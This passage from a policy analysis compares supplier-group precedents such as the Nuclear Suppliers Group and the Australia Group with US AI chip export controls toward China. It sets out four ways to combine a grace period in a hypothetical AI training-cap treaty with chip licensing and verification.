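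India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, give the IAEA wider inspection rights at the civilian sites, and match its export rules to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group then waived its usual conditions for exports to India's inspected civilian programme.

| | Before September 2008 | After |
|---|---|---|
| India's class under the treaty | Non-nuclear-weapon state, not a member | The same |
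| Inspections that suppliers required | All nuclear activities | The civilian programme |
| Nuclear imports | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Allowed for inspected civilian facilities |
| Membership of the suppliers' group | No | Still no |

Singh welcomed the decision as the end of a "technology denial regime" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). But the waiver permitted exports without obliging anyone to sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that Australia, a uranium exporter, intended to keep its ban and that Japan had a similar policy. Both governments later signed nuclear agreements with India.

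The waiver is also hard to reverse. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become void if India tested again, but the text provides only for consultations. Because the group works by consensus, a single member could block a decision to end the trade.

The exception was unfair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, because India obtained similar trade while keeping its bombs. One diplomat's reaction was "NPT RIP?" But no country has left the treaty over it. India and Pakistan have both sought to join the suppliers' group, but its members have not agreed to admit either.

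China's record as a supplier complicates its complaints. In 2004 it used the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for old contracts to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan, and other members objected that the document it cited was not a supply agreement. Russia had used the group's exceptions in a similar way to supply India. A country facing a group of suppliers may find one willing to stretch the rules.

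The H200 policy of January 2026 also improved China's treatment without changing its formal group. The United States needed 44 other governments to agree to the change for India, whereas BIS could make the change for China on its own and can reverse it the same way. India's government made the nuclear commitments itself, while the H200 conditions bind American exporters and their Chinese customers.

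### Chemical weapons and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, so no group of members has a special right to keep them. It also makes a stronger promise on trade than Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Under Article XI of the convention, members must not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They must also review their trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's aims.

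When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, a separate group of suppliers had already been coordinating export controls for more than a decade. In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal commercial channels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Several governments responded by aligning their export rules in what became the Australia Group. Its controls cover exports to countries outside the group, as NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* explains, and many of those countries are members of the convention. A German supplier, for example, may need a licence to sell an Iranian pesticide maker a chemical that the convention permits for that use.

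Iran, China and many non-aligned countries have objected to this arrangement. They argue that the convention has its own inspectors, so a member that passes inspection should not need further approval from a club it had no part in creating. They read Article XI as forbidding the additional controls.

Members of the Australia Group can answer that the Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that licensing exports is one way to comply, since inspectors cannot track every sale of a reactor vessel or a common ingredient. Article XI forbids only restrictions that are "incompatible" with the convention, and the group and its critics disagree about which ones are.

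The parties have never settled this. During the final negotiations in 1992, the Australia Group's members promised to review their controls, aiming to lift them for countries that fully complied with the convention. The promise made the text easier to accept, but the controls remained. When the group met in Paris in June 2026, its members, 42 countries and the European Union, were still harmonising their export rules while making their own licensing decisions (Australia Group, 2026).

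China's position has softened. In its 2024 working paper, China accepts that governments may control dual-use goods and cites the Australia Group's stated wish not to impede chemical trade as consistent with China's own aims. China also runs the same kind of export-control system. A Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper on the convention describes a 2024 list of dual-use exports that includes nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items.

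Nearly every country, including China and Iran, joined the convention despite the trade dispute, and members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but it did so because of its civil war, not export controls. Members' worst arguments have been about such attacks. In June 2018, eleven mostly Western countries called a special session, where members gave the inspectorate the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela had questioned the organisers' motives, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

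### What the biological convention adds

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention also promises exchange, and the Australia Group controls biological exports too. But this convention has no inspectorate, so a country cannot cite international inspections as proof that it needs no further checks.

The dispute has therefore become part of a larger negotiation over how to strengthen the convention. Members set up a working group for this in 2022, and UNODA reports that its mandate includes cooperation under Article X and possible legally binding measures. Governments that want technology can make their support for inspections conditional on getting it. This can delay inspections that might have made exporters more willing to sell.

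Nearly all countries have also joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Its gravest known violation, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, began in the 1970s, before the Australia Group existed.

### How far these cases apply to AI chips

Members of all three treaties have tolerated supplier controls for decades while continuing to complain about them. An AI agreement could probably survive a similar dispute, but a dispute over AI chips would strain it more.

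The older controls on nuclear and chemical exports were meant to stop countries from making weapons they had promised by treaty not to make. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has also required every country to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. US chip controls are also meant to preserve an American lead. If an AI treaty capped training in the United States and China, denying China chips for smaller, permitted projects would not enforce the cap.

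China makes a similar distinction in its 2024 working paper. It accepts the purposes of the existing supplier groups but attacks an unnamed country for wanting to rebuild CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted technology exports to communist countries. CoCom is a closer parallel to the chip controls than the supplier groups are, in that it targeted rival powers.

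The nuclear suppliers also let most buyers qualify to import a reactor by accepting inspections of all their nuclear activities. China has no comparable way to qualify for Blackwell chips, because BIS has not said what kind of AI inspection would end its presumption of denial.

Refusing to export AI chips also harms the buyer more than refusing to export enrichment technology. A country that cannot buy enrichment technology can still run a power station on imported fuel, but a Chinese developer has no equal substitute for Blackwell chips. The restricted chips are the main input for the whole AI industry, including its harmless uses.

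Peaceful use is also harder to verify for AI chips than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records, but chips can easily be switched between permitted and prohibited work. The nuclear treaty could leave "peaceful" fairly vague because it mainly prohibited explosive devices. An AI treaty would need to specify which training runs were permitted before anyone could claim a right to chips for them.

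The number of suppliers also matters. The nuclear guidelines change slowly because 48 governments must agree by consensus, which helps buyers plan, whereas the United States can change its chip policy within weeks. American control of the key designs also makes it harder for another supplier to sell what the United States refuses to, as Russia and China did in the nuclear trade. This makes the controls more effective but also strengthens China's grievance.

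If the United States broke a promise to supply chips, China could also retaliate in ways that most targets of the nuclear rules could not, as the 2025 bargain over critical minerals showed. It would not be limited to protesting at a review conference.

China is already trying to extend the language of these treaties beyond weapons. Article IV refers to exchanging equipment, materials and information for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), repeats much of that wording without the word "nuclear". The assembly first adopted it that year by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions.

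On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the assembly adopted a resolution under the same title for the fourth time. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, linked it to the rapid development of AI and condemned the use of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). The resolution does not oblige the United States to license any chips, but it suggests that China would ask for a general right to peaceful technology in an AI treaty.

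## Ways to combine export controls with a grace period

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies. None of the reported outcomes gave China extra time to meet a safety duty or offered it chips for accepting one. Any plan to combine a grace period with export controls would have to be designed from scratch, and Congress may soon limit what a president could offer.

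### The AI talks of 2026

*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina, said that export controls and AI safety both loomed over the leaders' May meeting. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration.

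The leaders met again in Washington on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

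Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

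That pledge is the most concrete AI commitment to come out of the talks. It applies to both countries equally, with no later date for China. Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was keeping it.

### What each side said about chips

The two sides disputed the chip controls at these meetings, but there is no sign that either side offered to trade them for safety commitments. Commerce announced its latest restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. BigGo Finance reported no breakthrough on the controls.

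The leaders' main trade forum, the Board of Trade, covers only "nonsensitive" goods, so it excludes advanced chips. The wider trade truce is a more likely place for a bargain. In September the two sides extended it by only two months, which appeared to push technology restrictions, tariffs and rare earths into the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. A consultant at the summit told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

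Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and credited Trump's "very firm line". He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing wants the restrictions lifted. In July an embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, told Washington to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Before the September summit, Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected the controls to tighten.

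The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026) that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen, Trump said of strong regulation, "Frankly, I won't allow that." The US government, which would have to grant China a delay, was therefore reluctant to accept binding limits on its own developers.

### Bills that would limit the president's discretion

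Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September visit. Republicans also want tighter controls. The lead sponsors of the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act are Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill.

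Congressional leaders plan to attach that bill and two others to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported the plan. His approval was the last the leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

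| Bill | Main provisions, as reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tells Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
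| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving partner governments 150 days to align their own controls |

BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little at first. But the president could no longer relax the policy as part of a treaty. If the ban became law at the end of December 2026, it would last until at least the end of June 2028.

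The 30-day review would restrain a president much less. It copies the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, as FDD Action (2026) explained when endorsing the House version in January. Commerce would send Congress each proposed licence, and Congress could block it by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

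The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists China among the countries the review would cover. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, would also put the licence requirement into law. Its stated purpose is to make BIS require licences for certain chips, so BIS could no longer drop the requirement by changing its own regulations.

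### Four possible arrangements

The hypothetical agreement described earlier required members to register data centres with computing power equal to 10,000 or more H100s, and capped training runs at 10^27 operations. Both requirements began in 2033 for China and in 2028 for other members. Negotiators could combine such an agreement with the export controls in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the United States gives | What China gets | How members check compliance |
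|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tracks | Acceptance of China's later dates | Time, with no promise of chips | Observation from outside until 2033 |
| Staged licences | More and better chips as inspections succeed | Time, and growing legal access to chips | Inspectors, and perhaps later the chips' own meters |
| Compliance test | Its freedom to sort treaty members by its own lists | A way to qualify for normal trade | An international body that certifies governments |
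| Equal core limits | A cap on its own developers, and later dates for China's lesser duties | A cap on American developers, and time for lesser duties | Inspection of the largest sites from the start |

### Separate tracks

The simplest arrangement would leave trade out of the agreement. A clause could state that nothing in the agreement requires a member to approve an export, and that no member may use a refused licence as an excuse for failing to meet an obligation. Without the second provision, China could still blame export controls if it failed to comply in 2033.

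In practice, Washington and Beijing keep export controls separate from talks on AI guardrails. They discussed guardrails in Shenzhen on the day the new chip restrictions took effect, so China is evidently willing to talk while the controls tighten. But talks require very little of China, and its willingness to accept a burdensome obligation under the same conditions is untested.

A delay gives China nothing compared with having no treaty, because without a treaty it has no duties to postpone. China's gain before 2033 would be the cap on American developers. The United States would be limiting its own companies for five years in return for a Chinese promise about the sixth. It would be hard to win approval for this from a Senate that voted 96 to 0 to deny China developing-country treatment under a refrigerant agreement.

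American officials would also have to watch China's data centres from outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of twenty technical methods for monitoring or limiting the use of AI chips. Electricity monitoring already works for coarse detection, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But a climate simulation can look much like AI training on an electricity meter, and Ansari found no published measurements of how often electricity monitoring raises false alarms. Washington could probably find a very large Chinese data centre without being able to tell what it was training.

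### Staged licences

Washington could instead use licences to buy back parts of the grace period. China would be free to wait until 2033, but if it registered its data centres and admitted inspectors earlier, BIS would approve more exports. A schedule might look like this:

| Year | Condition | Most that BIS would license that year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | China registers its large data centres and admits inspectors | 100,000 H200s | 100,000 |
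| 2030 | One year of inspections without a serious violation | 100,000 H200s | 100,000 |
| 2031 | Two years without a serious violation | 100,000 B200s | 228,000 |

The B200 figure comes from dividing its TPP of 36,000 by the H100's 15,800. Suppose China bought everything on offer and then expelled the inspectors at the start of 2032. It would keep all the chips:

100,000 + 100,000 + 228,000 = 428,000 H100-equivalents

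Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips offered as a reward for accepting inspections could perform 10^27 operations in about 68 days. That is enough computation to train a model at the cap without monitoring.

Opponents of chip sales object to any such trade. FDD Action argues that advanced American chips "must never be used" for AI systems that support China's military and intelligence services. Faisal quotes Warren, who backs all three bills, as saying, "Don't send chips to China." Ansari's review supports a more technical objection. Export controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, and for what, but they provide no means of doing so. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

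Supporters can answer that licensed chips, unlike smuggled ones, would go to inspected buildings. This helps only if legal supply replaces smuggling. A buyer with a secret project would still prefer chips that inspectors didn't know about, and honest buyers might add the licensed chips to the ones they already had.

The early rewards may also be too small. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, and Beijing has kept out most of the licensed chips. China would probably value Blackwell chips more, but Congress is about to ban them. A promise to deliver them in 2031 might be less attractive by then, since Huawei's output for 2026 alone is about twice the total in the table.

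### Chip-based verification as a condition for licences

BIS could license chip exports on the condition that inspectors can check the chips electronically. Location tracking is the method closest to being used. The Chip Security Act would require it or a similar form of inventory monitoring. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track the chips for US government audits.

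Location data would help inspectors detect a chip that had moved from Hangzhou to an undeclared site, but it would not show whether a chip that stayed in Hangzhou was ranking videos or training a model above the cap.

To enforce a training cap, inspectors would need a meter that counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers built these counters to find faults, and anyone with access to the chip's control software can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

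A stronger design, which Ansari credits to Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls with every authorised computation, and each controls circuits that the chip cannot work without. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. The blocks would take up little space. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

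10,000 blocks × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If development began in January 2027, metering would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. China's grace period in the invented agreement ends in January 2033, so inspectors would have to rely on visits, seals and sales records for most or all of it.

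Beijing would also worry about who controlled the allowance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including whether it could be tracked or shut down remotely. If American officials could refuse to renew an allowance, they could switch off a Chinese data centre during an unrelated dispute. A treaty body could hold the keys and renew them automatically unless it found a violation. The two countries would then argue over that body's voting rules, because China could block any finding that required consensus.

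Ansari suggests trying to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, since no chip can be made tamper-proof against a determined state. This is a sensible standard for a declared data centre that inspectors visit regularly. It offers much less protection against a government that has decided to leave the agreement and no longer cares whether anyone notices.

### Shipped chips and reversible promises

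In a deal that trades chips for inspections, each side gives up something it cannot take back in return for something the other can cancel. The United States cannot recall chips once they are in China, but China can expel inspectors in a day. China also takes a risk, because BIS can change its licence policy overnight, and foreign inspectors would still know where China's data centres are and how many chips they hold after the licences stopped.

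Export licences offer little security. The House version of the AI Overwatch Act would end any existing licences for the transfers it covers when it became law, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. If the final version kept this provision, a Chinese company could lose its right to chips it had ordered but not yet received.

Smaller deliveries would reduce what each side could lose at once. If BIS licensed 100,000 H200s a year in monthly batches, each batch would have about 8,300 chips, and Washington could stop deliveries within weeks of a violation. China would keep the earlier batches. Their loss of value over several years would be a penalty, but a slow one compared with a 68-day training run.

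Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them. Since November 2026, BIS has required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale, so it could approve more of these sites as the first reward for inspections. The chips never enter China, and a Malaysian operator can end a customer's access within a day. Cutting off access would prevent further training on those chips, but the customer could keep any finished models it had already copied to China.

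China's risk is harder to reduce. The agreement could require a year's notice before Washington tightens a licence policy, except after a violation. But BIS has treated six months' notice as enough time for Chinese buyers to stockpile, and a president's promise would not stop Congress from passing a stricter law. Starting with rented chips would at least limit what China has to pay for in advance.

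### A compliance test in place of country lists

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) contains the first detailed proposal for a compliance test. It suggests an international body that would certify governments rather than companies. Auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed safety standards and enforced them on its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries AI chips. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where other countries can restrict the airlines of a country that fails an audit.

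O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose name recalls President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, has a similar structure. Member countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control over chips to keep non-members from undercutting the rules. Ansari also describes Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

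Certification by an outside body would give China a set of actions it could take to improve its access to chips, which the present controls lack. China could qualify without leaving D:5 if BIS wrote a licence exception for certified countries. However, the US government would give up a great deal, because the outside body's judgement would replace its own. The pending House bill names China, so if it became law, a certificate would have no effect on it unless Congress amended it.

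A grace period makes it harder to design a test for which countries can buy chips. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had extra time to comply but still counted as parties, so the ban on trade with non-parties did not apply to them. If an AI agreement copied this, China could buy unlimited chips from 2028 while remaining free to train models of any size until 2033. A provisional certificate could prevent this by letting China buy chips only for sites it had already opened to inspectors. China would get the full certificate once the cap on model size applied to it.

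Every leading AI power might fail an honest test at first. Ansari found that American, European and British rules all rely on developers' own figures for computing power, and that none of these governments has an independent technical way to verify them. If the United States failed, the other members could hardly punish it by withholding chips that American companies design. Huawei's production and China's network of partners would partly protect China too. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a Shanghai conference in July.

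The threat of exclusion would work best on countries that import their chips. Malaysia, for example, has been on the BIS list of countries with a high risk of diversion since November. Washington could offer to take Malaysia off the list once an international body had certified that its data centres were registered and open to inspection. The United States would give up little, and smuggling through Malaysia would become harder. The arrangement would also test the certification process on a country that isn't a military rival before anyone tried it on China.

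### Equal limits on dangerous training

The fourth arrangement would give China extra time only for less important duties. The training cap and the inspections needed to enforce it would bind every member from the first day. The export controls would stay as they are.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also supports restrictions starting in an agreement's first stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, goes further in its 2025 draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training and tracks AI chips, and the treaty's central prohibition would apply to every party.

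To decide what could safely wait, negotiators would need to know which data centres are able to break the cap. At the earlier rate of about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day for each H100, the number needed to reach 10^27 in a year is:

10^27 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19 × 365) ≈ 80,000 H100s

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, is just large enough. A site half that size would need two years. The agreement could set its threshold for immediate inspection at 40,000 H100-equivalents, to leave a margin for chips that run more efficiently, and give China more time before inspections of smaller sites.

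| Duty | Most members | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap of 10^27 operations | 2028 | 2028 |
| Inspection of sites with 40,000 or more H100-equivalents | 2028 | 2028 |
| A list of all sites with 10,000 or more, with chip counts | 2028 | 2028 |
| Inspection of sites with 10,000 to 40,000 | 2028 | 2030 |

The list has to come early because developers can spread one training run over several buildings. Ten linked sites with 39,000 H100s each would all escape inspection until 2030, but together they could reach the cap in about 75 days. If China had to declare them in 2028, inspectors could at least ask whether fast connections linked them, and the agreement could count linked sites as one, as the November rule does. Undeclared sites would remain a risk, and only their power use and heat could reveal them.

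A strict cap also leaves little room for a grace period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the cap used here. About 80 H100s could perform that many in a year. Almost any room full of AI chips could then be used for a serious violation, so no member could safely delay inspections for long.

China would get no chips from this arrangement and only a two-year grace period for some of its inspections. Its main reason to sign would be the cap's limit on the American companies now ahead of it. The cap would also stop Chinese developers at once, so the United States would not have to wait until 2033 for its main benefit.

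The United States may be harder to persuade than China. Trump has ruled out strong regulation, and American developers would give up more under a cap because they have more chips with which to exceed it. The pledge on military decisions shows that both leaders will accept the same duty on the same date when it requires only small concessions. A training cap would require much larger ones, as well as inspectors in both countries.

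Negotiators could offer China a small reward for accepting inspections without reopening the chip dispute. If China admitted inspectors to its smaller sites before 2030, BIS could license more rented computing power for Chinese companies abroad, and withdraw those licences if the inspections stopped.
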